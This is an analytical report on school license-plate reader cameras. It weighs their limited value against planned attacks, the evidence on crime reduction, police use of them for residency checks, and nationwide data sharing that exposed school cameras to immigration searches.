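For a plate reader to stop an attack, four things have to go right:

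- The attacker comes by car and passes a camera.
- The car's plate is already on a hot list.
- The alert arrives early enough to make a difference.
- Somebody sees the alert and intervenes.

*Protecting America's Schools*, a US Secret Service study (Alathari, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019), examined 41 planned attacks on K-12 schools from 2008 to 2017. The attackers were 12 to 18 years old and averaged 15. Most states don't let 15-year-olds drive alone, so many of the attackers probably came on foot, by bus or in someone else's car. One 14-year-old did drive. He shot his father, drove to his former elementary school and opened fire near the playground. A camera there could have read the plate, but the school probably had no reason to put it on a hot list of plates that trigger alerts.

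The hot list is the weakest part of the system because it would probably have missed most of the attackers. Of the 41 attackers, 37 were current students, whose cars would be expected in the school parking lot. Two attackers were serving suspensions at the time. Another had transferred to an alternative school, and one boy's mother had withdrawn him because he was about to be expelled. A school might have listed those four, about 10% of the attackers, but at least one of them was 14 and probably didn't drive.

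Even a carefully kept list could miss an attacker. Ten of the attacks happened on the attacker's first day back after an absence. If the absence was a suspension that had just ended, the school would have been right to take the plate off the list that morning.

The Secret Service study can't show how often outsiders attack schools, because it covers only current and recently former students. GAO, Congress's auditor, counted 318 school shootings over the ten school years ending in 2019. Students and former students fired in 49% of them, people with no relation to the school in 12%, and parents or other relatives in 5%. In another 19%, the shooter's relationship to the school was unknown. Johnson's *Most schools using behavioral threat assessment* reports a similar share for 1966 to 2025, when current and former students made up 46.2% of shooters at schools.

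These counts include accidents and arguments that turned violent. Riedman, who runs the K-12 School Shooting Database, explains in *Six common factors in the school shooting at Abundant Life Christian* that planned attacks are more often the work of students. Riedman calls the attackers "insiders" because they know the building and its security procedures.

A hot list makes more sense for a parent who has threatened a teacher, since the school knows who he is and he has no routine reason to be there. But parents and relatives accounted for only 17 shootings in the ten years GAO studied, and a hot list could have helped only if the school had identified the danger beforehand.

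Alathari and colleagues found that 83% of the attacks lasted five minutes or less, and 44% were over within a minute. Police arriving from off campus didn't end any of them. Officers stationed at the schools ended five, and local police who happened to be on campus ended one. An alert when the car reaches the gate could warn staff before the attack begins, but the warning might last only as long as it takes the attacker to park and walk inside.

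Staff sometimes have more time to respond. Riedman writes that in January 2024, a 17-year-old student at Perry High School in Iowa spent 22 minutes in a school bathroom with his weapons. Staff could have acted on an alert in that time if the student had driven past a camera in a car the school had already listed.

License-plate cameras also wouldn't have prevented the Uvalde shooting, which led Fulton County to buy its cameras. The gunman, a former student, crashed his grandmother's truck near the school and walked the rest of the way. A camera at the parking lot entrance wouldn't have read the plate, and the school had no reason to put it on an alert list. Police in the building then waited more than an hour to confront him.

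The sight of a camera seems unlikely to deter the 41% of attackers whose motives included suicide, since a plate reader mainly raises the risk of being identified later. Fourteen of the 41 schools already had security cameras of some kind. One student hoped that footage of his attack would end up on YouTube. The 14-year-old who drove to his old elementary school chose it over his middle school because the middle school was better protected.

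People who notice warning signs have a better record of preventing attacks. Most of the attackers had told someone what they intended to do. Rave Mobile Safety's *U.S Secret Service Analysis Shows Plots Against Schools Shared Ahead of Time* describes a separate Secret Service study of 67 planned attacks. In one case, a student told classmates about his plan, one of them reported him, and the school got him to a mental health center. Only seven of the 41 schools in the earlier study had a system for reporting such concerns.

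The strongest argument for plate readers is that they could add to this work. As of 2025, as many as 85% of schools had a threat assessment team, a group of staff who evaluate students whose behavior worries others, according to Johnson. If a team concludes that an expelled student with a car is dangerous, an alert when he drives up to the gate could be valuable. Such a case may occur somewhere, but few of the known attacks fit that description.

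Caity Peak, a former police officer who works on policing strategy for Flock, cautioned schools at a 2025 security conference against buying technology only for the worst case. She said such purchases are harder to justify than ones that also help with daily operations (SecurityInfoWatch, *GSX School Safety Session Urges Multi-Use Tech Adoption*, 2025).

### Finding the car afterwards

Plate readers are much better at helping police after a crime, because nobody needs to have suspected the driver beforehand. On December 13, 2025, a gunman killed two people and wounded eight at Brown University in Rhode Island. Police had a tip about a gray Nissan with Florida plates. They searched a network of more than 70 Flock cameras and found that the car had passed them 14 times since December 1 (Gioino, 2026, *Meet Flock, the $8 billion startup backed by a16z and Tiger*). The plate led them to a rental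 company, and they traced the suspect to a storage unit in New Hampshire less than a week after the shooting.

In the same case, the cameras helped solve the crime but did not prevent it. They had photographed the car repeatedly before the attack, but it was an ordinary rental car and nobody was looking for it.

In a K-12 example from Whitehall, Ohio, cameras alerted police to a stolen car, and officers followed it to Walnut Ridge High School. They arrested two teenagers and found a gun and spent shell casings in the car, according to 10TV's *2 teens arrested who stole car, had stolen gun*. The case began with an ordinary stolen-car alert to city police, so it isn't evidence that the school needed its own camera.

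The other example is from Flock Safety's *Georgia School System Serving Nearly 100,000 Students Sees Improved Crime Deterrence*. Two parents argued through their car windows in a school drop-off line, and one brandished a gun and drove away. The other parent ran inside and reported a partial plate and a description of the car. School security and police searched nearby Flock cameras, found the car and caught the driver. Police could have looked up the owner from a full plate without cameras, but they had only a partial one, so the search probably saved them a good deal of time.

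### Flock's share of solved crimes

Such cases show that plate readers can help, but it is harder to establish how often they do. The best-known figures come from Flock, which estimates that its technology supported about 1 million investigations and incidents in 2025.

Flock Safety's *How Effective Is Flock?* (2026) explains the calculation. Flock surveyed its police customers, and about a tenth of them, nearly 700 agencies, replied. Those that tracked the cases Flock helped with gave their counts, and the others estimated a percentage. Flock took estimates from 307 agencies and weighted them using FBI data so that larger departments counted for more. It concluded that its technology had assisted in about 20% of cleared cases, which are cases police have solved, usually by making an arrest.

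To get from there to a million, Flock started with national crime figures for 2024 and adjusted them for falling crime. It assumed that just over 40% of the country's crime occurs in its customers' jurisdictions and applied the 20% to the cases cleared in those jurisdictions. Then it added missing people and investigations in which Flock provided only a lead or helped a neighboring department. Flock describes the results as "directional estimates rather than audited totals".

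That caution is warranted because many of the agencies were guessing, and all of them had chosen to buy the product. Flock checked that the agencies that replied were similar in population to its other customers, but agencies that find the cameras most useful may have been more likely to reply. The survey also covered drones and gunshot detectors. Most importantly, a case counts as assisted even if police would have solved it anyway.

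The City of Raleigh reports that Flock helped its police clear 134 cases in 2025, 92 of them by arrest, and recover 87 stolen vehicles. Police in a city of nearly half a million people presumably clear thousands of cases a year, so Flock probably helped with well under 20% of them.

Two years earlier, Flock had made a bolder claim in *10% of Reported Crime in the U.S. Is Solved Using Flock Technology* (2024), which put the number of crimes solved with its products at over 700,000 a year. Flock's researchers had analyzed data from 123 police agencies and scaled the result up to all customers. IPVM, a publication that covers the surveillance industry, reported that two Flock employees wrote the underlying paper and consulted two academics.

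One of those academics, Johnny Nhan of Texas Christian University, later distanced himself from the work. "I personally would have done things much differently," he said in 404 Media's *Let’s Talk About the Flock Study That Says It Solves Crime*. Nhan had found that the information police departments collect was too varied and incomplete for meaningful statistical analysis.

Flock's two claims are also hard to reconcile. Police solve fewer than a fifth of the roughly 7 million serious crimes reported in the United States each year. If Flock had helped solve 700,000 of them, that would be about half of all solved cases nationwide. Its newer estimate is that it helps solve 20% of the solved cases in places with just over 40% of the crime. That works out to about 8% of solved cases nationwide, even though the network had grown. The estimates may cover different kinds of crime, which could explain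 part of the gap.

Flock also reported in 2024 that one additional plate reader per sworn officer correlates with a 9.1% higher clearance rate, according to Atlanta Community Press Collective's *Flock, Ring and Atlanta’s network of more than 28,000 integrated cameras* (2026). A department with 100 officers would have to add 100 cameras to reach that ratio. If the increase is relative, a clearance rate of 20% would rise to about 22%. Departments that buy many cameras may also have more money or more detectives, so the cameras may not be the cause. In Atlanta, where Flock is based, the outlet found that the city's large camera network hadn't improved clearance rates.

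### Do plate readers reduce crime?

A few independent researchers have tested whether crime falls where police use plate readers. In the best early studies, researchers randomly chose where police would use the readers. Those readers were mounted on patrol cars, though, while schools buy fixed cameras.

| Published | Place | Readers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | Two neighboring jurisdictions | Patrol cars, randomized | No detectable effect on car theft |
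| 2012 | Mesa, Arizona | Patrol cars, randomized | More recoveries and arrests, no drop in theft |
| 2017 | Buffalo, New York | Roadblocks | Violent crime down in one analysis, up in another |
| 2019 | Charlotte, North Carolina | Fixed | No clear gain in solved cases |
| 2025 | Atlantic City, New Jersey | Camera network | Fewer shootings and car thefts, cause unclear |
| 2026 | 216 police agencies | Fixed | 11% fewer car thefts, cause disputed |

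Cynthia Lum and colleagues at George Mason University ran the 2011 experiment, sending camera-equipped patrols to places with a lot of car theft. In Mesa, Taylor, Koper and Woods compared officers who had plate readers with officers who checked plates by hand (*Combating Vehicle Theft in Arizona*, 2012). The readers helped officers find stolen cars, and Carr notes in *Estimating the Crime Prevention Effects of License Plate Readers* that they produced more matches than manual checks. But the readers did not discourage theft. According to Reason Foundation's *Automated license plate readers require scrutiny—and due process*, a 2013 paper by the same three researchers found that car theft later declined on the routes where officers had checked plates by hand.

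Charlotte had a large network of fixed cameras, which makes it more relevant to schools. In *The Impacts of Large-Scale License Plate Reader Deployment on Criminal Investigations*, Koper and Lum (2019) examined whether the cameras helped police solve cases. Police initially seemed to have become better at solving car thefts and robberies in the areas with the most cameras. Once the researchers accounted for differences between the cases, the improvement was no longer distinguishable from chance, Reason Foundation explains. Crime fell in Atlantic City, but the city had started another crime-fighting program the same month it introduced the cameras.

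Scott Mourtgos and Ian Adams, both criminologists and former police officers, published the largest study in August 2026. They used Flock's installation records to find when 216 police agencies switched on their first cameras between 2017 and 2023, and compared those agencies with thousands that had none. Flock supplied the records but didn't fund the research, according to Flock Safety's *Independent Study* (2026).

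The method compares changes over time in towns that install cameras with changes in towns that don't. Suppose car thefts fall from 100 a month to 80 in the towns with cameras, and from 100 to 90 in the others. Thefts in the towns with cameras are then about 11% lower than they would have been if they had followed the same trend as the others. Mourtgos and Adams estimated a decline of this size for the first year. They also found that the arrest rate for car theft rose by about 16% and that, among stolen cars that were recovered, police recovered them about six hours sooner.

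The comparison is only fair if both groups of towns would have had the same trends without the cameras. West (2026) points out in *ALPRs and Vehicle Theft* that car thefts in the agencies that bought cameras were already falling, relative to the others, during the four months before installation. Arrest rates had also begun to rise. A police department might buy cameras as part of a wider campaign against car theft, and the campaign would then have caused some of the improvement. West works for the Institute for Justice, which challenges plate reader programs in court, but the earlier trends are in Mourtgos and Adams's own results.

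The study also measured the ratio of car theft to other property crime, which fell by 5.2%. This result is more convincing because the ratio had followed similar trends in the two groups before the cameras arrived. The researchers add in City Journal that the decline in car theft lasted through the year and other property crime didn't fall as much, which fits an effect of the cameras better than a general drop in crime. A modest reduction in car theft therefore seems plausible, but 11% may be too high.

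Even an 11% drop in car theft would be small for a school district. A district that loses nine cars a year from its parking lots would lose eight. That might matter in Cleveland, where thieves were taking employees' cars, but it is weak evidence that the cameras would reduce fights, weapons or threats. Mourtgos and Adams didn't examine violent crime, and they measured theft across whole police jurisdictions, which have far more cars to steal than a staff parking lot.

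### Do cameras make pupils feel safer?

Research on ordinary security cameras in schools isn't encouraging either. *Comprehensive approaches to addressing mental health needs and enhancing school security*, a paper on a randomized trial of school safety programs, reports that in earlier studies cameras didn't significantly reduce the number of students who said they had been victims. Some studies linked cameras to more physical victimization and fear. But schools with more violence are probably more likely to install cameras, so the cameras may not have caused these problems.

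In interviews for *Safety and Inner City Neighborhood Change*, some students at a school in a redeveloped neighborhood said its new cameras made them feel secure, and one mentioned the cameras and guards when asked whether school felt safe. Parents and students interviewed for *School Built Environments and Bullying Behaviour* thought bullying happened where there were no cameras, such as in toilets and changing rooms. A policymaker in the same study wondered whether cameras just moved the bullying elsewhere.

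A plate reader at the parking lot entrance doesn't record bathrooms or hallways, so it is unlikely to affect bullying. Its effect on how students feel is harder to predict. Many won't notice it, and those who do may feel protected or watched, perhaps depending on whether they think the police are looking for someone in their family.

Flock's Georgia case study has no crime figures from before or after the cameras were installed, although its title includes "Improved Crime Deterrence." It reports "a noticeable shift in attitudes" after the cameras arrived, but the three percentages under "Key Results" come from surveys unrelated to the cameras. One is the share of parents worried about gun violence at school, and another is the share of teachers who want to quit or transfer.

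### What a proper test would look like

There appears to be no independent evaluation of plate readers in K-12 schools. A large district could produce one fairly cheaply by installing cameras in stages and choosing the order of schools at random. Researchers would use police reports of car thefts, break-ins and trespassing to compare schools that had cameras with those still waiting for them. They would also need to count crimes on nearby streets, in case thieves had moved there, and to survey students and staff before and after the cameras were installed.

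The trial should probably include several districts, because one may have too few thefts to tell the cameras' effect from chance. A district with 70 schools and two car thefts per school each year would have 140 thefts. An 11% reduction would prevent about 15, but chance alone could easily change the total by 12 from one year to the next. A third group of schools could spend the same money on lighting or a guard, which would show whether cameras are the best use of it.

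edCircuit recommends that districts publish an annual count of alerts, searches, confirmed matches and incidents in which the cameras helped. This would be useful for deciding whether to renew a contract, and few districts seem to publish anything like it. But it would measure how much people use the cameras, and a busy system doesn't necessarily make a school safer.

Planned attacks are too rare for any trial to establish whether plate readers prevent them. Alathari and colleagues identified 41 in ten years, 39 of them at public schools, and the country has roughly 100,000 public schools. At that rate, a district with 70 schools would expect one attack about every 370 years. Even if the true rate were ten times higher, researchers would wait decades for a result.

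Investigators could learn more from past attacks by recording how each attacker arrived, whose car it was, whether the school had any reason to put its plate on a watch list, and how many minutes passed between the attacker reaching the gate and the first shot. Police files probably contain much of this already.

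## What do school police search for?

School police in Texas have used Flock cameras to investigate "road rage," "speeding on campus," "vandalism" and "criminal mischief," according to audit logs that The 74 obtained. An officer investigating speeding probably already had a complaint and needed the cameras only to find the car. The reporters found no evidence that the districts ran immigration searches, though outside agencies did.

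School staff sometimes run searches themselves. At Oconomowoc High School in Wisconsin, the district's director of buildings and grounds ran three searches on June 1, 2026, over a missing or stolen cooler for a fundraiser called "Grilling to Give". In August, the principal ran three more to look for a missing black Kia. The district leases four cameras and has no specific policy on them, according to FOX6 News' *Oconomowoc Area School District leases Flock cameras* (2026). Its superintendent said the cameras had also helped police investigate thefts and vandalism on campus, and had alerted them to people who weren't allowed there.

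Some searches concern much more serious crimes. Fulton County, Georgia, says its cameras helped police catch a man this year after a woman was shot dead outside Palmetto Elementary School, WSB-TV reported. Critics there worry about the district monitoring when students go home and "who they go to lunch with".

Aldrete found that school police in Clark County, Nevada, ran about 70 searches in 2025, or about one for every 3,600 pupils, and logged them as investigations or with a case number. A much smaller district in Georgia has run about one search a year for every 20 pupils just to check where families live.

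### Checking where a pupil lives

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, analyzed millions of police searches of Flock data and published the results in May 2026. Some of the searches were residency checks, to find out whether a pupil's family lives in the school district.

Buford City Schools, northeast of Atlanta, has about 6,000 students and its own police. Between January 2025 and March 2026, its officers ran more than 375 Flock searches and gave the reason as school residency verification, or just "RV". These made up more than half of all their searches over the 15 months, and three quarters of all their searches in the first three months of 2026.

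A district spokesperson defended the searches, telling Appen Media, a local news company, that Buford is "highly sought-after" and has continuing problems with residency fraud. The spokesperson said Flock is "one of the tools we use to verify residency" and that it protects the school system for families who live in the district.

City and township police run these checks too. In Delhi Township, Ohio, police ran 35 searches related to students at five schools during three months of spring 2025. They pointed out that the district warns parents that a false statement of residency may be a felony. After EFF asked about the searches, the department looked into them and said that officers had searched only when someone believed a family had given false information, not for every form.

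This is a better justification than Buford's, because it starts with a suspicion about a particular family. But the department didn't say how much evidence an officer needed before searching, or how many suspicions were right. It promised to change how officers document such searches, both in Flock and in its own records. That should help anyone who audits the log, but it doesn't restrict when an officer may run a search.

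In August 2026, Delhi's police chief, Jeff Braun, defended the township's 16 cameras as a way to solve and prevent crime, recover stolen property and find missing people. A new public web page about the system lists immigration enforcement, traffic enforcement and personal use as prohibited uses, according to WVXU's *Delhi police chief defends Flock camera use, promises transparency* (2026). Neither list, as WVXU describes them, mentions residency checks, although the department could argue that these count as solving crime because falsifying an enrollment form is a crime.

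EFF also found school residency searches by police in Cortland, Ohio, and Lincoln, Alabama. Several other agencies entered only "residency" or something similar. One was the Illinois Department of Natural Resources, whose officers may have been checking who qualified for a resident's fishing license.

### Why districts care

Districts look for pupils who live outside their boundaries mainly to save money. Thomson Reuters' *Building trust in public schools*, which promotes the company's residency software, puts the average cost of educating a pupil at $16,526 a year. At that rate, a district that found 20 such pupils would save about $330,000. The real saving would be smaller, because 20 children spread over 13 grades are unlikely to require an extra teacher or classroom, and some state funding may leave with them.

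Crowding and fairness also matter in popular districts such as Buford, where residents pay local taxes for schools that families just across the boundary would like to use. Those families may see lying about their address as the only way into a better school. Thomson Reuters notes that nearly half of all states require districts to accept students from elsewhere, so a choice of school that leads to an investigation in one state may be legal in another.

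In Illinois, enrolling a child who lives outside the district can be a crime. River Trails School District 26's *Residency Verification* warns parents of this and lists what may prompt a full investigation by an outside company, including returned mail, an altered lease and "chronic student tardiness". Lateness is weak evidence that a student lives outside the district, because it could result from an unreliable car or a teenager who oversleeps as well as a long drive from another town.

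Districts traditionally settle doubts about a student's residency by asking for more documents or visiting the home. A residency officer with 22 years' experience, quoted in Thomson Reuters' *Modernizing student residency verification*, says visits take a lot of staff time and can alienate families. The company also argues that AI has made utility bills easy to forge. A plate search takes seconds and doesn't require a home visit, which helps explain its appeal.

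### What the reads can prove

A plate search shows where a car was, but a residency check is about where a child lives. Consider a nurse who lives in the district with her son and works nights at a hospital in the next county. The boy's aunt stays with him while she is away. On a typical day, three cameras read the nurse's plate:

| Time | Camera | If the family lived outside the district | What actually happened |
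|---|---|---|---|
| 6:30 p.m. | Highway, leaving the district | Going home | Going to work |
| 7:25 a.m. | Highway, entering the district | Bringing the boy to school | Coming home from work |
| 7:55 a.m. | School entrance | Dropping him off | Dropping him off after collecting him from home |

The reads fit both explanations, and a month's reads would look even more suspicious than a day's. The best clue in the nurse's favor is the half hour between the last two reads. If the drive from the highway to the school takes ten minutes, she must have stopped somewhere, but an officer who already suspects her may not think to check.

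Plate searches can lead to a different mistake when a student has two homes. Suppose a girl lives mainly with her mother, two blocks from school, but spends Wednesday and Thursday nights with her father in the next town. He drives her to school on Thursdays and Fridays, and she walks on other days. Over four school weeks, a camera at the school reads his plate on eight mornings, each time shortly after a camera in his town has read it. The cameras don't record her on the 12 mornings she walks. An officer searching his plate would correctly conclude that he lives outside the district and might wrongly conclude that she does too.

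Searching the mother's plate would show only where her car was. Whether the girl may attend the school depends on the custody arrangement and the state's rules, so a court order or a conversation with the parents would be more informative than either search.

A lack of reads is even weaker evidence. Most residential streets have no camera, so a car can park in a driveway inside the district every night without producing a read there. The search also covers only the retention period, which is 30 days in Delhi, so a search in October can't show where a family lived when it filled out the form in August.

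The McKinney-Vento Act, a federal law on homeless students, generally lets a child whose family has lost its home stay at the same school, even if the family now sleeps outside the district. The law covers families who have moved in with relatives because they have nowhere else to go. Their license-plate reads would look just like those of a family that had lied about its address.

Plate data is more useful when a camera is in the right place. If a camera at the entrance to an apartment complex in another town records the family's only car arriving every evening and leaving every morning, including weekends, the car is probably kept there. That would be a good reason to visit the address on the enrollment form, but it wouldn't show where the child sleeps. A family that knew about the cameras could also avoid detection by using a grandparent's car.

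### What else a search turns up

An officer checking an address sees every plate read the search returns, including those unrelated to school. EFF points out that the results can reveal when a family goes to the doctor, where it worships, when it goes out at night and where it vacations. They may also include trips by other people who use the car, such as an older brother who borrows it on weekends.

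Buford's officers ran some residency searches across more than 5,800 networks nationwide. Only cameras in and around Buford could help show whether a family lived in the district, while a camera in Florida could reveal only that the family had traveled there. Officers could have answered the same question with far less intrusion by searching only nearby cameras during the hours before and after school. They may have searched nationwide because the software makes it as easy as searching locally.

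### Plate data from a broker

A school district without Flock or any cameras of its own can buy access to plate data from Thomson Reuters, whose CLEAR database combines property records, vehicle records and information about people's relatives and associates. Thomson Reuters sells plate data as a separate product and describes it as "ad hoc images collected randomly", which can show where a car has been but not where it is now.

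School District 126 in Alsip, outside Chicago, uses CLEAR. Its *Statement Regarding District Residency Verification Practices* (2026) lists license plate data among the sources that may help show whether a family lives at its stated address. The superintendent, Craig Gwaltney, wrote that the district borders several others and that Illinois ties school funding to enrollment. He said about 200 Chicago-area districts use the technology. That figure probably counts districts that use CLEAR, which they can buy without the plate data.

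Gwaltney also wrote that trained staff review a family's documents before any enrollment decision, and that no decision is based on a single data source. He declined to discuss individual cases, so his statement leaves open whether any child has lost or been denied a place there because of plate data. EFF did not report how many of the searches in Buford or Delhi ended with a child leaving a school. Without those outcomes, nobody outside the districts can tell how often the searches expose a false address or lead to an investigation of an honest family.

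Thomson Reuters itself warns that plate data "should not be used as the sole basis" for enrollment decisions, noting that vehicles may be borrowed, shared or connected with temporary living arrangements. Sharing a car or staying with relatives is common, especially among families with little money.

The harm from a misleading result depends on what the district does next. Lincoln-Way High School District 210, also in Illinois, requires a family whose address CLEAR can't confirm to fill out a form and send in documents, according to its *Residency Verification*. For an honest family, that means an evening of paperwork. If a district instead refused to enroll the child and left the parents to appeal, the same error could keep the child out of school for weeks.

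Sycamore Community School District in Ohio used CLEAR's plate data to find a missing family, according to Thomson Reuters' *How Sycamore Community School District uses CLEAR to fulfill their mission*. The district now also uses CLEAR for residency checks.

### How far to trust the stated reasons

Nearly everything known about these searches comes from the reasons officers gave for them. Flock offers a standard list of reasons, but the logs also contain abbreviations and free text. The Institute for Justice's *The IJ Database of ALPR Abuse* (2026) reports that "cj," "stolen" and "inv" were the reasons given for almost a third of 230,000 searches in Norfolk, Virginia, over two years. One officer repeatedly entered "la la la la" without anyone noticing.

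Vague reasons probably make residency checks look rarer than they are. If an officer enters "inv" when checking a suspected false address, the entry looks the same as one for a burglary case. The same is true of any of Clark County's 70 searches logged only as "investigation", though an auditor can look up the police report if there is a case number. A plausible reason can also hide a personal search. The Institute for Justice lists a school resource officer in Georgia who was suspended over searches of relatives and coworkers.

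Other entries give the wrong reason for the search. Police in Davidson, North Carolina, logged one as "Employment Background", but their chief told EFF that it concerned a possible protective order violation discovered during a background check. In Little Elm, Texas, a police captain told The 74 that a detective had chosen "immigration" while helping federal agents with a sex crimes investigation and a terrorism case. Police gave both explanations after someone had questioned the searches, and the logs alone can't confirm them.

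EFF's reading of "RV" in Buford's log is almost certainly right, because some entries spell out the phrase and the district has confirmed that it uses Flock this way. But this term is ambiguous too, and in another department's log it could refer to a stolen camper.

The logs that agencies release are often incomplete. The network audit log, which records searches by outside agencies, shows the reason and case number but not the plate or the officer's name, according to Have I Been Flocked's *How to Request Audit Logs*. Logs from Dunwoody, another Georgia city, had no column for reasons, according to Have I Been Flocked's *Data update* (2026). The update also found that Flock had changed how it categorizes searches. A sudden rise in one category may reflect new labels rather than new behavior.

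Hidden plates also make it hard to count the families involved. Buford's 375 searches could have covered 375 different cars, which would suggest routine screening, or 40 cars that officers looked up repeatedly, which would suggest that they followed some families for weeks.

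## Who outside a school district can search its cameras?

In Alvin, Texas, the school district's police and officers from more than 3,000 other agencies, some as far away as Indiana and Florida, can search the district's eight Flock cameras. The outside officers have access because the cameras are part of the national lookup, a search of every network whose owner shares it with agencies nationwide.

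### The sharing settings

Flock Safety's *Setting the Record Straight* (2025), a statement by chief executive Garrett Langley, describes the choices. The administrator of a police network can:

- keep its reads private
- share them with particular agencies, one at a time
- share them with every agency within a set distance, such as 10 miles
- share them within the state
- join the national lookup

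The national lookup accepts only a complete plate number, so an officer in Georgia can use it to search for where a particular car has been, but not for every white pickup that visited a school in Texas.

Agencies that opt in to sharing can all search one another's cameras, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). Flock told Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon that 75% of its law enforcement customers had opted in, the ACLU reports. A school police department that wants to track a car across state lines therefore has to let thousands of people outside the district search its own cameras.

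Suppose the district with the gray Honda in its student parking lot has joined the lookup, and a deputy in Indiana enters the Honda's plate. The software checks the plate against the reads from every network in the lookup and returns any matches. The deputy doesn't select the school's cameras and may not know they exist. Flock then records the search in the audit log of every network searched, including those with no match.

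Curtis Phillip, a police lieutenant in Mesquite, Texas, told The 74 that officers have "no efficient mechanism to exclude specific entities, such as school districts". A district can, however, exclude itself by leaving the lookup.

A school district can leave a camera-sharing network only if it knows it has joined one. In Security Management's *Clocking Flock*, Eric Atstupenas, a lawyer for the Massachusetts police chiefs' association, says that some platforms share broadly by default and that "consent on paper is not the same as a decision in fact". He mentions a police chief who hadn't known that his department had joined a nationwide lookup.

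Sharing settings can also be wrong. Police in Oxnard, California, had chosen to share only within the state, but an audit found that Flock had enabled a nationwide query, according to *Ohio city workers are covering automated license plate readers with trash bags* (Rogelberg, 2026). In Cleveland, records showed more than 160 immigration searches of the city's network in 30 days, although the city prohibited them. Government Technology reports that officials blamed Flock for mistakenly connecting fire department drones to the national lookup, which nobody noticed for months.

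Sharing with fewer agencies can still mean sharing with hundreds. In Manvel, a city next to Alvin, 535 outside agencies had access to the police department's plate reads, most of them in Texas and the rest in Louisiana, according to ABC13's *Manvel city council votes to end Flock camera use* (2026). That is about a sixth of the number that searched Alvin's cameras. Flagstaff, Arizona, restricted sharing much more before it gave up its cameras. It left both the statewide and national lookups and shared with only two local agencies, according to Michigan Public's *Why some cities are ditching their Flock license plate readers* (2026).

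### 733,000 searches of eight cameras

The best evidence about outside searches of school cameras comes from an investigation that The 74 published with The Guardian in February 2026. It drew on audit logs from six Texas school districts. The NOTICE Coalition, a network of researchers and advocates who want to end mass surveillance of young people, obtained the logs and gave them exclusively to The 74. The 74 also filed public records requests and analyzed the searches.

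The coalition has a clear position on the cameras, but the logs are Flock's own records, and several police agencies confirmed the searches attributed to them. Earlier, in May 2025, 404 Media used the same kind of log, which activists had requested from an Illinois police department, to expose searches made for Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), according to The Barbed Wire (2025). The 74 was the first to report that such searches included school cameras.

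Between December 2025 and early January 2026, more than 3,100 police agencies ran over 733,000 searches that included Alvin's cameras. Thirty agencies gave immigration-related reasons for 620 of the searches, under 0.1% of the total.

With this many searches a day, the district has little control in practice. At ten seconds per entry, one person in Alvin would need over 65 hours to read a single day's log. Searching a spreadsheet for the word "immigration" is much easier, but checking whether a search had a proper purpose means contacting the agency that ran it. None of the police officials The 74 contacted said they used their audit logs to check that other agencies' searches were legitimate.

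The total doesn't show that police were unusually interested in Alvin's schools, though. The Texas Department of Public Safety, the state police, has over a hundred times as many cameras, yet slightly fewer searches reached its network in a month, according to an analysis by The Texas Tribune:

| | Alvin school district | Texas state police |
|---|---|---|
| Period | December 2025 to early January 2026 | June 2026 |
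| Cameras | 8 | at least 940 |
| Searches | over 733,000 | about 615,000 |
| Agencies searching | over 3,100 | 3,075 |
| Searches with immigration-related reasons | 620 | 111 |

Both networks were open to nationwide searches, and one national search appears in every member's log. Both logs therefore mostly measure how often police use the national lookup, and a district with one camera would have had roughly as many searches as Alvin. Multiplying Alvin's 620 immigration searches by the number of school districts with cameras would count many searches more than once.

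The great majority of searches of Alvin's cameras had stated reasons other than immigration, so it would be wrong to describe the cameras as mainly an immigration tool. But that small share doesn't help a family whose car an officer is looking for. Sharing the cameras nationwide to help find stolen cars and missing people also opened them to the 620 immigration searches.

After the Tribune asked why more than 2,800 agencies without signed agreements had searched state police cameras, the state police said they would limit access to agencies that had signed one. A school district with eight cameras could set the same limit.

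### Who was looking for immigrants?

Three agencies ran over half of the 620 immigration searches. The sheriff's office in Grant County, Indiana, ran 238. Its chief deputy told The 74 that one deputy had run them all for a confidential investigation. The logged reason was "Immigration (civil/administrative) – Test", so it is unclear whether the deputy was looking for anyone. The Texas state police and the Florida Fish and Wildlife Conservation Commission each ran more than 60.

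The 74 also found that searches for civil reasons, such as finding someone who is in the country unlawfully, were more than twice as common as searches about immigrants suspected or convicted of crimes. Without Grant County's 238 entries, the two kinds of search may have been about equally common.

Some agencies searched under the 287(g) program, which gives local officers some immigration enforcement powers. Three of the ten agencies with the most immigration searches in Alvin's logs take part in the program, which has grown by 600% during President Trump's second term. Police can also help ICE without joining it. *Flock cameras provide ICE with new deportation tool* (Giaritelli, 2026) reports that more than 2,300 police departments assist ICE, and that this assistance can include sharing Flock data.

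Justin West, a constable in Galveston County, Texas, said that deputies with these federal powers used Flock to find the "locations and travel patterns" of people they were seeking. He said some of the searches in Alvin's log led to arrests. In Carrollton, Georgia, an officer with Flock access ran searches at the request of federal agents. Lieutenant Blake Hitchcock said that when federal agents want help with an immigration case, "we will assist them — no questions asked".

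Hitchcock also gave an example of why police value searching beyond their own area. In 2020, his department used Flock cameras to rescue a one-year-old kidnapped at gunpoint about 60 miles away. Sharing within a wide enough radius could have covered that distance without opening the cameras to the whole country, although a kidnapper can drive beyond the radius.

Other departments disputed the label on their searches. Texas City police said theirs had nothing to do with enforcing immigration law and blamed a "clerical error". In Mesquite, Phillip said officers had been looking for a suspect wanted on felony charges who was believed to be in the country unlawfully. Little Elm police said their detective had picked the wrong reason.

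If these explanations are right, the true number of immigration searches was somewhat below 620. But it could also be higher, because an officer helping ICE can enter "investigation" or a criminal offense as the reason for a search. The number in the state police's log may have fallen to 111 because officers were running fewer immigration searches by June, or because they had become more careful about how they labeled them.

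### Did a school camera find anyone?

The logs record that a search included Alvin's network, but not whether any of the district's cameras produced a match. A match may have come from a camera in another state, or there may have been no match. An arrest after a search is therefore not evidence that a school camera led police to the person.

Most of the immigration searches were unlikely to find a match in Alvin. The Texas sheriff's search mentioned earlier covered about 83,000 cameras, roughly 10,000 times the district's eight. A deputy in Indiana looking for a local car would have had little chance of finding it outside a school near Houston. Galveston County had a better chance because it borders Alvin's county, and people there may well drive past the district's cameras.

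The logs also can't show whether the cars belonged to pupils' families, especially as some school cameras are on public roads.

The 74 found no immigration searches by the districts themselves and no evidence that they knew of other agencies' searches. Officers from other states could search Alvin's cameras for immigration purposes, but settings that The 74 obtained suggest that the district had blocked its own officers from doing so.

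### The Border Patrol's access in Huffman

In May 2025, the Huffman school district's campus police chief's assistant gave the Border Patrol direct access to the district's cameras, so agents could search them without asking a local officer for help. The 74 didn't report how many searches agents ran, if any, and the district said only that it was reviewing the matter.

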